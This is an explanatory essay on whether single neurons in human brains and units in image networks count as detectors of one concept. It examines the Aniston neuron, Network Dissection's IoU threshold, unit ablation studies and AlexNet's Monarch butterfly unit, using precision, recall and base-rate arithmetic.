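The patient with the Aniston neuron saw 87 pictures, including seven of Aniston alone. The neuron fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 300 and 600 milliseconds after these seven appeared, and was nearly silent for most of the others. Quian Quiroga and colleagues used an ROC curve to measure how well the neuron's response separated the seven pictures from the other 80. The area under the curve (AUC) was 1.00, meaning that each of the seven produced a stronger response than any of the others.

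The researchers repeated the analysis for the other responsive units and compared each AUC with those of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. A unit passed if its AUC was higher than all 99. Of the 132 units, 51 passed: 38 for a person, six for a landmark, five for an animal and two for a food. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94.

This test is a little easier than it looks, because a unit was tested on a person only if it had already responded to at least one picture of that person. If that picture ranks first and the rest are ranked at random, the expected AUC is about 0.57 for a set of seven pictures and 0.67 for a set of three. The random groups have no such advantage. The median AUC of 0.94 is far above both figures, but the invented adjective neuron also had an AUC of 0.94, and its F1 was only 0.56. Many of the 51 units may therefore have missed some pictures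 of their person or fired for other people.

The Aniston neuron did not respond to pictures of Jennifer Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, and the analysis counted those pictures as outside the class. The neuron's perfect score is therefore for detecting pictures of Aniston alone, and it would have scored lower if the class had included every picture of her.

In another patient, a multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the opera house, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues treated them as one landmark and got an AUC of 0.97. This case is relevant to Harding's criterion that a representation must be able to be wrong. The patient's own mistake is independent evidence of an error, which is missing in the case of the made-up adjective neuron and "stone".

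### Drawings and written names

Seven photographs of one actress share many features, such as her hair and the shape of her face, and a neuron could respond to all seven because of just one of these features. To address this, researchers can test whether the response is invariant, meaning that the neuron still responds when the class members look different.

One neuron in a different patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and to the written words "Halle Berry". It did not respond to other drawings or to pictures of Catwoman that were not of Berry, which rules out the explanations that it responds to line drawings or to the costume. A facial feature can't explain its response to the written name. Responses to a hundred similar photographs of Berry would be weaker evidence than responses to this small, varied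 set, because the photographs would all fit the same rival explanations.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both pictures of a person or object and the written name. For the other units that passed the ROC test, the evidence that they respond to identity comes mainly from their responses to different pictures of the same person or object.

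### A hundred pictures out of thousands

A neuron that responds to Halle Berry and to none of 90 other pictures may still respond to hundreds of things that the patient never saw. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tried to calculate how many. They defined a neuron's sparseness, *a*, as the share of all the things a person can recognise that make the neuron respond. If every value of *a* is equally likely at the start, and the neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, the probability density for *a* becomes

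(S + 1) × [S! ÷ (s! (S − s)!)] × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

For a neuron that responds to one picture out of 100, this curve peaks at 1%, but there is a 5% chance that *a* is above about 4.6%. If the patient can recognise 10,000 things, the neuron might respond to 100 of them, or to more than 400. A grandmother cell, which responds to only one person, would produce the same record if that person were among the pictures.

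Waydo and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the units in each of 34 sessions, 1,425 units in total, including those that never responded. With the five-standard-deviation rule, their average estimate of *a*, the fraction of stimuli a neuron responds to, was 0.54%. They assumed that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, so each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. If the medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, roughly five million would respond to each object. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the estimate of *a* rises to 1.2%, so the number of things a neuron "detects" depends heavily on how strong a response must be to count.

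The calculation assumes that all units are equally sparse. At a sparseness of 0.54%, a typical session should have 15.9 responsive units, but the average was 7.9. Those units responded to 16.4 pictures between them, an average of at least two per unit, while the model predicts 1.3. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good. The mismatch suggests to me that some units respond to several things while many others respond to almost nothing.

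Waydo and colleagues also left out half of the unresponsive units, in case those have some other function, and the estimate rose to 0.9%. Other biases make the estimate too high. An electrode picks up only a few of the 100 or more neurons within its range, because most stay silent, and the pictures showed things the patients knew well. They therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. Zimmer (2009) reports that Quian Quiroga later estimated a few dozen images per neuron.

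In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already rejected the idea of one neuron for each person. Some of their units responded to more than one person or object, and the sessions were too short to test more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities. They also would have been unlikely to find any pictures that produced a response if each neuron responded to only one person or object. If each neuron responded to one of 10,000 things, a session with 42 units and 88 pictures should produce about 0.4 responses, whereas Waydo and colleagues counted an average of 7.9 responsive units. The comparison is rough because the researchers favoured pictures that were likely to produce responses, but that selection would have to account for a twentyfold difference.

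### Bowers's defence of grandmother cells

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks critics of grandmother cells have been rejecting a theory nobody holds. His paper *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that responds most strongly to one familiar category, such as a well-known person. It may also respond more weakly to similar categories, and the brain identifies the person when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. Several neurons may share the same preference.

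Much of Bowers's argument concerns a study of monkeys by Chang and Tsao (2017). They found that each neuron tracked one dimension of facial appearance rather than responding to a single human face, and that about 200 neurons together could identify a face. Bowers replies that the faces were unfamiliar to the monkeys, and no version of the theory predicts a dedicated neuron for a stranger. Similarly, he answers the objection that the brain has too few neurons for every possible object by saying that a person needs a neuron for a particular tulip only if they can tell it from other tulips.

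These replies work against Chang and Tsao, but the estimate by Waydo and colleagues concerns things that people do recognise. Bowers's best answer to it is probably that a response above five standard deviations need not be the neuron's strongest. A neuron could respond moderately to 100 things and much more strongly to one. The 2005 data give him some support, since only two of the eight units that responded to two individuals or objects were single neurons. But to confirm his version, researchers would have to show that nothing else the patient knows produces a stronger response, and they cannot show that with a hundred pictures.

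### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call these neurons concept cells. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 339 that responded to at least one picture. They excluded 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 "selective" units. They counted as concept cells only the 86 selective units that also responded to the written name of what their picture showed.

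The ROC test of 2005 accepted invariance across different pictures, whereas this definition also requires a response to the written name. But any unit that meets this definition responds to exactly one picture by construction. The test with written names covered at most twelve items per session. Niediek and colleagues acknowledge that any of the unresponsive units might have qualified if the right concept had been among the pictures.

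Their patients also learned a short story built from the pictures and then recalled its items in order. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred item reappeared on the screen than before other items did. No picture or name of the item was in view during those seconds, so the finding extends the cells' invariance from different images to memory. It doesn't show that recall depends on these cells, because that would require an intervention.

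Other recordings have varied the context. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) found that context did not alter the responses, in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) reports only 50 neurons that represented a specific combination of a picture and a question about it. Dornier (2026) also found concept cells in the temporal pole, outside the medial temporal lobe.

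There is less agreement on whether the cells respond in an all-or-none way. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, found nearly binary coding of identity. *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a preprint from 2025, reports graded responses. During the session, software analysed the spikes and chose new pictures based on their similarity in meaning to pictures that had already triggered responses. Responses weakened gradually as the meaning moved away from the preferred concept, most steeply in the hippocampus.

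The second method includes pictures closely related to the person or place a neuron responds to, which a fixed set of celebrities and landmarks mostly lacks. If a neuron's response weakens gradually as pictures become less related to one person, a test with few related pictures will make it look like a detector of that person alone. The two findings may still be compatible, since a neuron could respond equally to every picture of one person and less strongly to pictures of related people.

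*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a neuron that responded to the actor Mr. T and his written name, and also to Dolph Lundgren. Both men played opponents of Sylvester Stallone's character in the *Rocky* films, but the neuron did not respond to Stallone. Arruda and Quian Quiroga take this as a sign that the neuron encodes an association from the patient's experience rather than the category "characters in *Rocky*". Results from only three actors are also consistent with many other explanations.

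They also criticise research that attributes some of these responses to shared visual features, because it showed each picture only once and set the threshold for a response at two standard deviations. If a neuron's spike counts followed a bell curve, about two pictures in 88 would pass that threshold by chance, and almost none would pass a threshold of five standard deviations. The criticism is sound, but a strict threshold discards the weak responses that would reveal a graded curve.

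### Grandmother cells in a network for tables

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from a hospital emergency department and four tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. The concepts were diagnostic codes. For each of the network's 2,304 neurons, they measured the mutual information between its activation and each code, and then calculated two scores:

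- surprisal = −log(share of neurons with at least as much mutual information about the code)
- selectivity = surprisal for the code ÷ sum of the neuron's surprisals for all codes

The best result was a neuron in the last layer, for the code covering congenital malformations. Its surprisal of 6.13 means it ranked fifth among the 2,304 neurons for that code. Its selectivity was 0.73, so its surprisals for all the other codes added up to only about 2.3. If there were 19 other codes, then for a typical one of them, nearly 90% of the network's neurons would carry at least as much information as this neuron did.

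Surprisal compares a neuron with other neurons, not with its own baseline as the 2005 rule did. The top-ranked neuron for any code gets the maximum surprisal of 7.74, even if its activation is only weakly related to the code. In the task of predicting critical outcomes, the selected neuron had the maximum surprisal for transport accidents, but its selectivity was 0.30 and the result was not statistically significant. The results were significant in two of the four tasks.

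Selectivity covers only the concepts on the list, a weakness it shares with a session of a hundred pictures. Knauer and Rodner note that a shorter list tends to raise the score. They conclude that they found no grandmother cells, since even their most selective neuron did not respond almost exclusively to one concept. Neither score gives the malformation neuron's precision or recall, so it remains unclear how often the neuron would be right about a patient.

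## Lamp and airplane units in image networks

A recording session in a hospital leaves time for about a hundred pictures, but researchers can run hundreds of thousands through an artificial network and record every unit. Researchers at MIT introduced two rules for labelling hundreds of units without studying each one at length, and they used the name "object detector" under both. Under the first rule, people look at the pictures that most activate a unit. The second compares the unit's activations, pixel by pixel, with the outlines of labelled objects.

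### The top-60 rule

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained a convolutional neural network (CNN), an image network whose units are filters, on 2.4 million photographs of 205 types of scene. The training labels named only the scene, such as "bedroom", and not the objects in it, such as a bed or a lamp. The researchers suspected that the network had learnt about objects anyway. They had taken pictures that it classified correctly and repeatedly removed the piece that mattered least to the classification, until the network misclassified the picture. In 87% of bedroom pictures, the part that remained included the bed.

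To find out what a unit responds to, the researchers ran about 200,000 pictures through the network and kept those that activated the unit most. They covered a small patch of each picture, measured the activation again, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions. A large change meant the covered patch mattered to the unit. From these measurements they worked out how large an area the unit actually responds to, and used this to crop the pictures to the regions that activated it.

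Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at the top 60 pictures for each unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that did not fit, and said whether the theme was an object, a part of one, a scene, or something simpler such as a texture or colour. As a check on careless work, they also had to reject three pictures with strongly negative scores. The unit's precision was the share of pictures that fitted the theme.

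When Zhou and colleagues compared the types of concept in different layers, they counted only units with a precision above 75%, which were about 60% of the units in each layer. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, treat the 75% cut-off as the definition of an object detector. They give the example of a lamp unit with a precision of 0.84, or about 50 pictures out of 60.

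This is precision at an extremely high threshold, because 60 pictures are 0.03% of 200,000. Like the 100 strongest activations of the made-up adjective neuron, it doesn't count misses, and the lamp unit probably has many. Zhou and colleagues found six lamp units among the 256 in the last convolutional layer, each for a particular type of lamp, so each should respond weakly to many lamps.

The workers also chose the label after seeing the pictures, which makes the rule easier to pass. A unit whose top 60 pictures included 35 table lamps and 15 ceiling lamps would fail as a table-lamp detector, with a precision of 0.58, but pass as a lamp detector, with 0.83.

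Zhou and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using the units to mark out objects in 8,220 pictures from another collection, in which people had already outlined the objects. They report very high performance for many units, but a unit didn't have to pass this test to get its label. They also compared the number of units for each object with how often that object was the most useful one for telling scenes apart, and found a correlation of 0.84. The correlation with how often the object appeared in pictures was 0.54. This suggests that training produces units for objects that help with the task, though it doesn't show that the network uses any particular unit.

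### Network Dissection, step by step

Asking people about every unit becomes impractical in larger networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling. (David Bau, who led this work, is not the Bau of the translation study.) They combined several collections of labelled pictures into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the collection records where in a picture the lamp is as well as whether there is one. The method has five steps:

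1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's map of activations. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, each map has 13 × 13 positions.
2. Pool the unit's activations from all positions in all pictures, and find the threshold that 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled picture, estimating the values in between, and mark the region where the activation reaches the threshold.
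4. For each concept, calculate the IoU of the marked pixels and the pixels labelled with the concept, using totals over all pictures that have labels of the same category, such as objects.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

The threshold in the second step is so strict that, in a map with 169 positions, fewer than one position per picture exceeds it on average. If a unit exceeded it at 40 positions for one large lamp, it would use up as many positions as 47 pictures are allowed on average.

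This strictness is why the IoU threshold is so low. Suppose a concept covers 5% of all positions and the unit fires strongly on 0.5%. Even if every strong activation falls on the concept, the overlap is 0.5% and the combined area is 5%, so the IoU is at most 0.10. In general, the highest possible IoU is the smaller of the two shares divided by the larger. The table gives this maximum for concepts of different sizes, along with the precision and recall of a unit that just reaches an IoU of 0.04.

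| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision at an IoU of 0.04 | Recall at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 4% |

The same cut-off therefore sets very different standards for common and rare concepts. For a concept that covers 10% of positions, about four fifths of the unit's strong activations have to be correct, while for one that covers 0.5%, fewer than one tenth have to be. If a concept covers more than 12.5%, no unit can pass. Some colours could well exceed that limit, since Broden assigns one of eleven colour names to every pixel, so the average colour covers about 9%.

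Bau and colleagues describe IoU as comparable across networks. The comparison is fair between units for the same concept, because every unit fires strongly on the same share of positions. A lamp unit and a sky unit can't be compared fairly this way, since the highest IoU each can reach may differ greatly.

### The complaint about 0.04

Freiesleben objects that the paper sets the cut-off at 0.04 "without further explication". He adds that even the best examples in the paper have an IoU of only about 30%, and that the method can link up to 37 units in one ResNet to the single concept "airplane".

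The ceiling on IoU partly answers this complaint. An IoU of 0.30 sounds poor if the maximum is 1, but the maximum is 0.33 for a concept that covers 1.5% of positions. The complaint is much stronger for small objects. A lamp usually takes up little of a picture, so its ceiling may be quite high, and a unit with an IoU of 0.04 is then far below it.

Bau and colleagues said in the original paper that their qualitative results are insensitive to the cut-off. A different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network, but the order of the networks stays the same. That stable order justifies their comparisons between networks, such as the finding that networks trained on scenes have more object detectors than networks trained on objects. It doesn't settle whether a single unit is a detector, because a unit may count as one at 0.04 and not at 0.05.

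They also have evidence that the rule does not find a label for just anything. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units. The mixtures preserve all the information, so a network that first undid the mixing would classify every picture exactly as before. If searching through 1,197 concepts were enough to find a label for almost anything, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the units, but they matched 80% fewer. The original units therefore have a special relation to the concepts, although the remaining 20% shows that the rule also labels some arbitrary combinations.

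A label can satisfy the original rule and still describe a unit badly. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, give the example of a unit whose best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.049. By that rule, the unit is a bullring detector. When they allowed combinations of concepts, the label became a list of sports grounds, including baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields, and the IoU rose to 0.169. "Sports ground" would be a better short label, but a method that chooses from a fixed set of concepts can use it only if it is in the set.

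Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. They showed raters 15 pictures for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units that people had already described convincingly. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, adds that the raters did not know which labels came from the computer.

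The two kinds of label sometimes disagree. For one unit, the computer chose "crosswalk" and a person wrote "horizontal lines". Both fit a picture of a crosswalk, so deciding between them would require testing the unit on window blinds and staircases. The raters couldn't settle such cases because, like the workers under the top-60 rule, they saw only the images that activated the unit most strongly.

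Neuroscientists have since borrowed the method. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* uses it to describe voxels, the small blocks of brain tissue that a scanner measures. It matches concepts to the output of a network trained to predict the voxels' responses, using pictures that the volunteers never saw, so the accuracy of the labels depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions.

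### Airplane unit 150

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a revised version of the method to VGG-16, a larger network trained to recognise 365 types of scene. They counted the top 1% of activations as strong, up from 0.5%, and kept the bar at 0.04. They also replaced the human-drawn outlines with those of a segmentation model, a network trained to label each pixel of a picture, which let them test the units on pictures of the same kind as the training data.

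Unit 150, one of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the training labels named airplanes. Five of the scene types, such as "runway" and "hangar", relate to aviation, but pictures of these places don't always contain an airplane.

An IoU of 9% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the pictures airplanes cover. The five aviation scenes make up 1.4% of the test pictures. If airplanes filled about a seventh of each of these pictures and appeared nowhere else, they would cover 0.2% of all positions. The unit has to fire strongly on 1% of positions, so its IoU could not exceed 20%. An IoU of 9% would then mean that the unit marks about half of the airplane area, and that about 10% of the area it marks is airplane. If airplanes covered 0.5% of positions, a unit with the same IoU would mark only a quarter of their area.

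The outlines are also imperfect. The segmentation model reaches an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects, even though its training included labelled objects, so some of unit 150's apparent mistakes may be errors in the segmentation.

Bau and colleagues' second test of the unit is more convincing. They used ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 object classes, two of which are airplanes ("airliner" and "warplane"). None of its pictures were in the network's training data. For each picture, they took the highest activation anywhere on the unit's map and predicted an airplane if it was above 23.4. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%. This is the average of the share of airplane pictures above the cut-off and the share of other pictures below it. If the two shares were equal, the unit would exceed the cut-off on 85.6% of airplane pictures and 14.4% of the others.

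Unlike the top-60 rule, this test counts misses as well as false alarms, and people had assigned the labels without knowing about the unit. But balanced accuracy doesn't account for how rare airplanes are, and Gale and colleagues argue that similar units produce too many false alarms to be good object detectors.

The two tests of unit 150 also measure different things. IoU depends on whether the unit marks the whole airplane, while the ImageNet test measures only whether it fires somewhere in the picture. A unit that responded to tail fins would do badly on IoU but might do very well on the ImageNet test. Makinwa and colleagues proposed a measure in between, called detection accuracy, which is the share of pictures containing the concept in which the unit's marked region touches it at all. This is a form of recall, so it is unaffected by whatever the unit marks elsewhere.

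In one study of a ResNet, detection accuracy tracked the network's performance more closely than IoU did. For each unit in the last layer, the researchers measured the network's accuracy on pictures in which the concept was present and the unit fired. Across units, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with detection accuracy and only 0.04 with IoU. Whether a unit's activation covers the whole object seems to matter little for recognising the scene.

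### Removing units from a classifier

By 2018, Morcos and colleagues had raised some doubt about whether networks rely on units like these. They found that removing highly selective units reduced a network's overall accuracy no more than removing other units did, and they warned that studying such units might be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is nearly always too small to notice there.

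The largest drop from removing a single unit was 50 points, on the class "waterfall". That unit responds to waterfalls, and removing it also lowered performance on fountains and hot springs. The match between what the unit responds to and which classes got worse is better evidence that it detects waterfalls than the size of the drop. With 365 classes, almost any change to a network will make some class do worse, but that class would be unlikely to match the unit's label by chance.

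Freiesleben finds the results unconvincing. He puts the average loss for the affected class at around 8% and regards the waterfall unit as an extreme case. He also expects that removing all 37 airplane units from the ResNet would hardly reduce its ability to recognise airplanes.

Two years later, Bau and colleagues removed units in groups. They first set each of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to zero, one at a time and without retraining the network, and ranked the units by how much this hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four units match snow, mountains, houses and trees. They ranked the units using the training pictures, and the results below are for new pictures.

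| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The accuracy on ski resorts is again balanced accuracy, here for distinguishing ski resorts from all other scenes. If the network seldom mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. It would recognise about 28% without the four units and about 7% without the 20.

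The results were similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points. Recognising a type of scene therefore depends mostly on a small group of units, and this dependence is much stronger than Freiesleben's reading of the earlier experiments would suggest.

But this experiment differs slightly from the one he had in mind. Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units because they mattered for ski resorts, not because they shared a label, so his prediction about the airplane units could still be right. The experiment also doesn't show that the snow unit matters because of snow. That would call for evidence that removing the unit also hurts recognition of other snowy scenes, and that it does more harm for ski resorts with snow in view than for those photographed in summer.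 The evidence for the waterfall unit comes closer, since the three scenes whose recognition suffered all contain water.

Bau and colleagues imperceptibly changed the pixels of a photograph of a ski resort to make the network answer "bedroom". The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds and sofas became more active at places where the picture showed neither. This looks very much like a false alarm, because the bed unit fired without a bed and the network gave an answer that fits a picture of a bed. Across 1,000 such attacks, the units that changed most were those that mattered most for the correct scene and for the false one.

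### A lamp-shade unit in an image generator

The same method finds matching units in networks that produce pictures. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic images. Bau and colleagues studied a 15-layer generator that makes pictures of kitchens from 512 random numbers. They recorded the units' activations as the network made each picture, then compared them with the objects in the finished picture. Unit 381 is active where lamp shades appear.

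Network Dissection's measure does not distinguish unit 381 in the generator from a lamp unit in a classifier. But unit 381 does not detect lamps, because it fires before the lamp exists and helps to produce it. A classifier's lamp unit fires in response to a lamp already in the picture. Someone who had only the activations and the finished pictures could not tell the two cases apart.

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) report a unit in a generator of dining rooms that matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, almost four times the score of airplane unit 150. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, which they chose separately for each unit and concept to make the activation as informative as possible. Even a perfect IoU would not make the table unit a detector of tables in the finished picture.

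A mistake also means something different for the two units. Unit 150 gives a false alarm if it fires at a picture without an airplane. If unit 381 fires and no lamp shade appears, the later layers have failed to draw one. This isn't a false alarm, because there was no picture yet in which the unit could detect a lamp.

For a generator, the useful question is whether a unit causes the object to appear. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced units off and on and looked at the resulting pictures. In the 2020 study, they ranked the units in a generator of church pictures by how well they matched trees. Switching off the top 20 removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

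Single units are less reliable causes. In the kitchen generator, unit 314 matches parts of windows, and a threshold on its highest activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture will have a large window. But the generator often produces large windows while the unit is inactive, so other units can presumably create them.

The effect of switching on a group of units depends on where in the picture they are switched on. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at a chosen place in a church picture, the generator usually added a door if the place was on a building, and the door's size and style suited the building. The same activations produced almost no doors in the sky or on a tree.

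## The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet

The lamp unit and the airplane unit were labeled under different rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between their scores comes from the units themselves. Gale and colleagues avoided this problem by applying several measures to the same units. They took a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and recorded its hidden units' activations on 721,536 pictures that the network had classified correctly. The Monarch butterfly unit scores almost perfectly on two popular measures of selectivity, although it doesn't activate for some Monarch butterflies and does activate for many thousands of other pictures.

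The unit is number 1199 in layer fc6, which follows AlexNet's five convolutional layers. Each unit in this layer receives input from the whole picture and outputs a single number, so there is no activation map to average.

### The 60 strongest pictures and the other 1,182 butterflies

Of the 60 pictures that activate fc6.1199 most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, an orange and black species that is one of ImageNet's classes. The unit therefore has a precision of 0.98 and easily passes the top-60 rule. But 1,241 of the 721,536 pictures show Monarchs, so the unit's recall at this threshold is only 0.05.

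Even a perfect detector would have low recall under the top-60 rule, because its 60 strongest pictures could include at most 60 of the class's 1,241. The rule leaves the other 95% of the class untested.

The better evidence against calling the unit a Monarch detector is that it outputs zero, its lowest possible value, for 72 of the Monarch pictures. No threshold above zero can count these as hits, so the unit's recall cannot exceed 94%. Its recall over all Monarchs may well be lower, because the sample leaves out those that AlexNet failed to recognise, and the unit could have output zero for a larger share of them. AlexNet classified all 72 correctly, so it can evidently recognise some Monarchs without any signal from fc6.1199.

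### How a selectivity of 0.92 arises

The second measure that flatters the unit is class-conditional mean selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from an index that neuroscientists use. It compares the unit's average activation on its preferred class with its average on everything else:

selectivity = (mean on class − mean off class) ÷ (mean on class + mean off class)

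The score is 0 if the unit has the same average activation for every class, and 1 if it fires for only one class. Unit fc6.1199 scores 0.92, which means its average activation on Monarchs is 24 times its average on other pictures, since (24 − 1) ÷ (24 + 1) = 0.92.

A unit can reach this ratio while firing on many pictures of other things, as long as it outputs zero for most of the rest. Suppose a unit has the same activation of 10 on every Monarch and on 30,000 other pictures, and zero on the remaining 690,000. Its average activation on non-Monarch pictures is about 0.42, so its selectivity is 0.92. Yet 96% of the pictures that activate it are not Monarchs.

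The 30,000 pictures could even make up whole classes. If ImageNet's classes were all the same size, a unit that fired equally on every picture from 43 of them, and on nothing else, would still have a selectivity of about 0.92 for any one of the 43. Doubling the number of pictures outside that class, by adding ones that leave the unit at zero, would raise the score to 0.96 without any change in the unit.

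Morcos and colleagues noted a different weakness. A unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, so they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which gives such units credit.

Another index has a similar name but works more like the top-60 rule. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) took N pictures, up to 100, that reached at least 70% of a neuron's highest activation. They counted the smallest number of classes, M, needed to account for a chosen share of the total activation on those pictures, and defined class selectivity as (N − M) ÷ (N − 1). Applied to the 60 strongest pictures for fc6.1199, the index would normally be exactly 1, because about 98% of them are Monarchs. Pictures outside the 60, including the 72 Monarchs that did not activate the neuron, could not affect the result.

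### Informedness and the arithmetic of rare classes

Gale and colleagues prefer measures from signal detection, which count both misses and false alarms. One is informedness, the recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 0 for a unit that fires equally often on members and non-members, and 1 for a perfect detector. At its best threshold, fc6.1199 has an informedness of 0.82.

This is a respectable score, higher than the airplane unit's. Balanced accuracy, the measure used for the airplane unit, is (1 + informedness) ÷ 2, so the butterfly unit's balanced accuracy is 91%. The airplane unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71.

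But informedness takes no account of how rare the class is. Monarchs are 0.17% of the pictures, or one for every 580 others. If *b* is the base rate, then

precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ [recall × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*)]

At a base rate of 0.17%, even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than there are butterflies. The table shows some combinations of recall and false-positive rate that give an informedness of 0.82.

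| Recall | False-positive rate | Hits | False alarms | False alarms as a share of strong activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 12.2% | 1,169 | 87,900 | 98.7% |
| 90% | 8% | 1,117 | 57,600 | 98.1% |
| 85% | 3% | 1,055 | 21,600 | 95.3% |
| 83% | 1% | 1,030 | 7,200 | 87.5% |

Gale and colleagues put the share of false alarms at over 99%, which is slightly higher than their other figures allow. Because the unit's activation is zero for 72 Monarch pictures, recall cannot exceed 94.2%. The false-positive rate is then at most 12.2%, and the share of false alarms at most 98.7%. The difference is too small to affect their argument. At a recall of 82%, hits would outnumber false alarms only if the false-positive rate were under 0.14%, or about one non-Monarch picture in 700.

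By the same arithmetic, nearly 99% of the pictures that activate the airplane unit above its threshold contain no airplane, if the unit's two error rates are equal and airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 equally sized classes.

The unit's precision depends partly on the proportion of Monarchs in ImageNet, which is a result of the dataset's design. If half of the pictures showed Monarchs, the unit in the first row of the table would have a precision of 0.89 without any change in its behaviour. Informedness has the advantage of being the same in both collections. But a detector's false alarms matter in the conditions where it has to work, and AlexNet has to distinguish Monarchs from 999 other classes, so a collection that was half Monarchs would be an unrepresentative test.

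A small test can fail to reveal the same problem. The patient with the Jennifer Aniston neuron saw 80 pictures that were not of Aniston alone. A unit with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would probably give no false alarms on those 80 pictures, but it would give about 720 on the non-Monarch images here.

### How much separation a detector needs

The strictest standard is perfect separation, in which every member of the class activates the unit more strongly than any non-member does. Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had found units that meet this standard in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Some units separated all the words containing a particular letter from all those without it.

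The networks had learnt to hold several words in memory at once, and Bowers thinks this explains the selective units. If a network represents each word as a pattern across many shared units, adding two patterns produces a blend, and it may be impossible to recover the original words from it. Giving a letter its own unit avoids this ambiguity. An image classifier that names one object at a time has much less need to avoid such blends. Perfect separation is also easier with a limited vocabulary than with 720,000 photographs of other things.

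Gale and colleagues found nothing close to this in AlexNet's hidden layers, but their case doesn't depend on such a strict test. They also propose a middle standard, under which an object detector should produce more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so its recall and precision should both be above 0.5 at the same threshold. The table compares this with other standards.

| Standard | Result for fc6.1199 |
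|---|---|
| Every Monarch above every other picture | Fails, because 72 Monarchs are at zero |
| More hits than misses, and more hits than false alarms | Fails at the top-60 threshold on misses, and at the threshold for an informedness of 0.82 on false alarms |
| More than 75% of the 60 strongest pictures in the class | Passes, with 98% |
| High class-conditional mean selectivity (no agreed cut-off) | Scores 0.92 |
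| Some information about the class | Passes |

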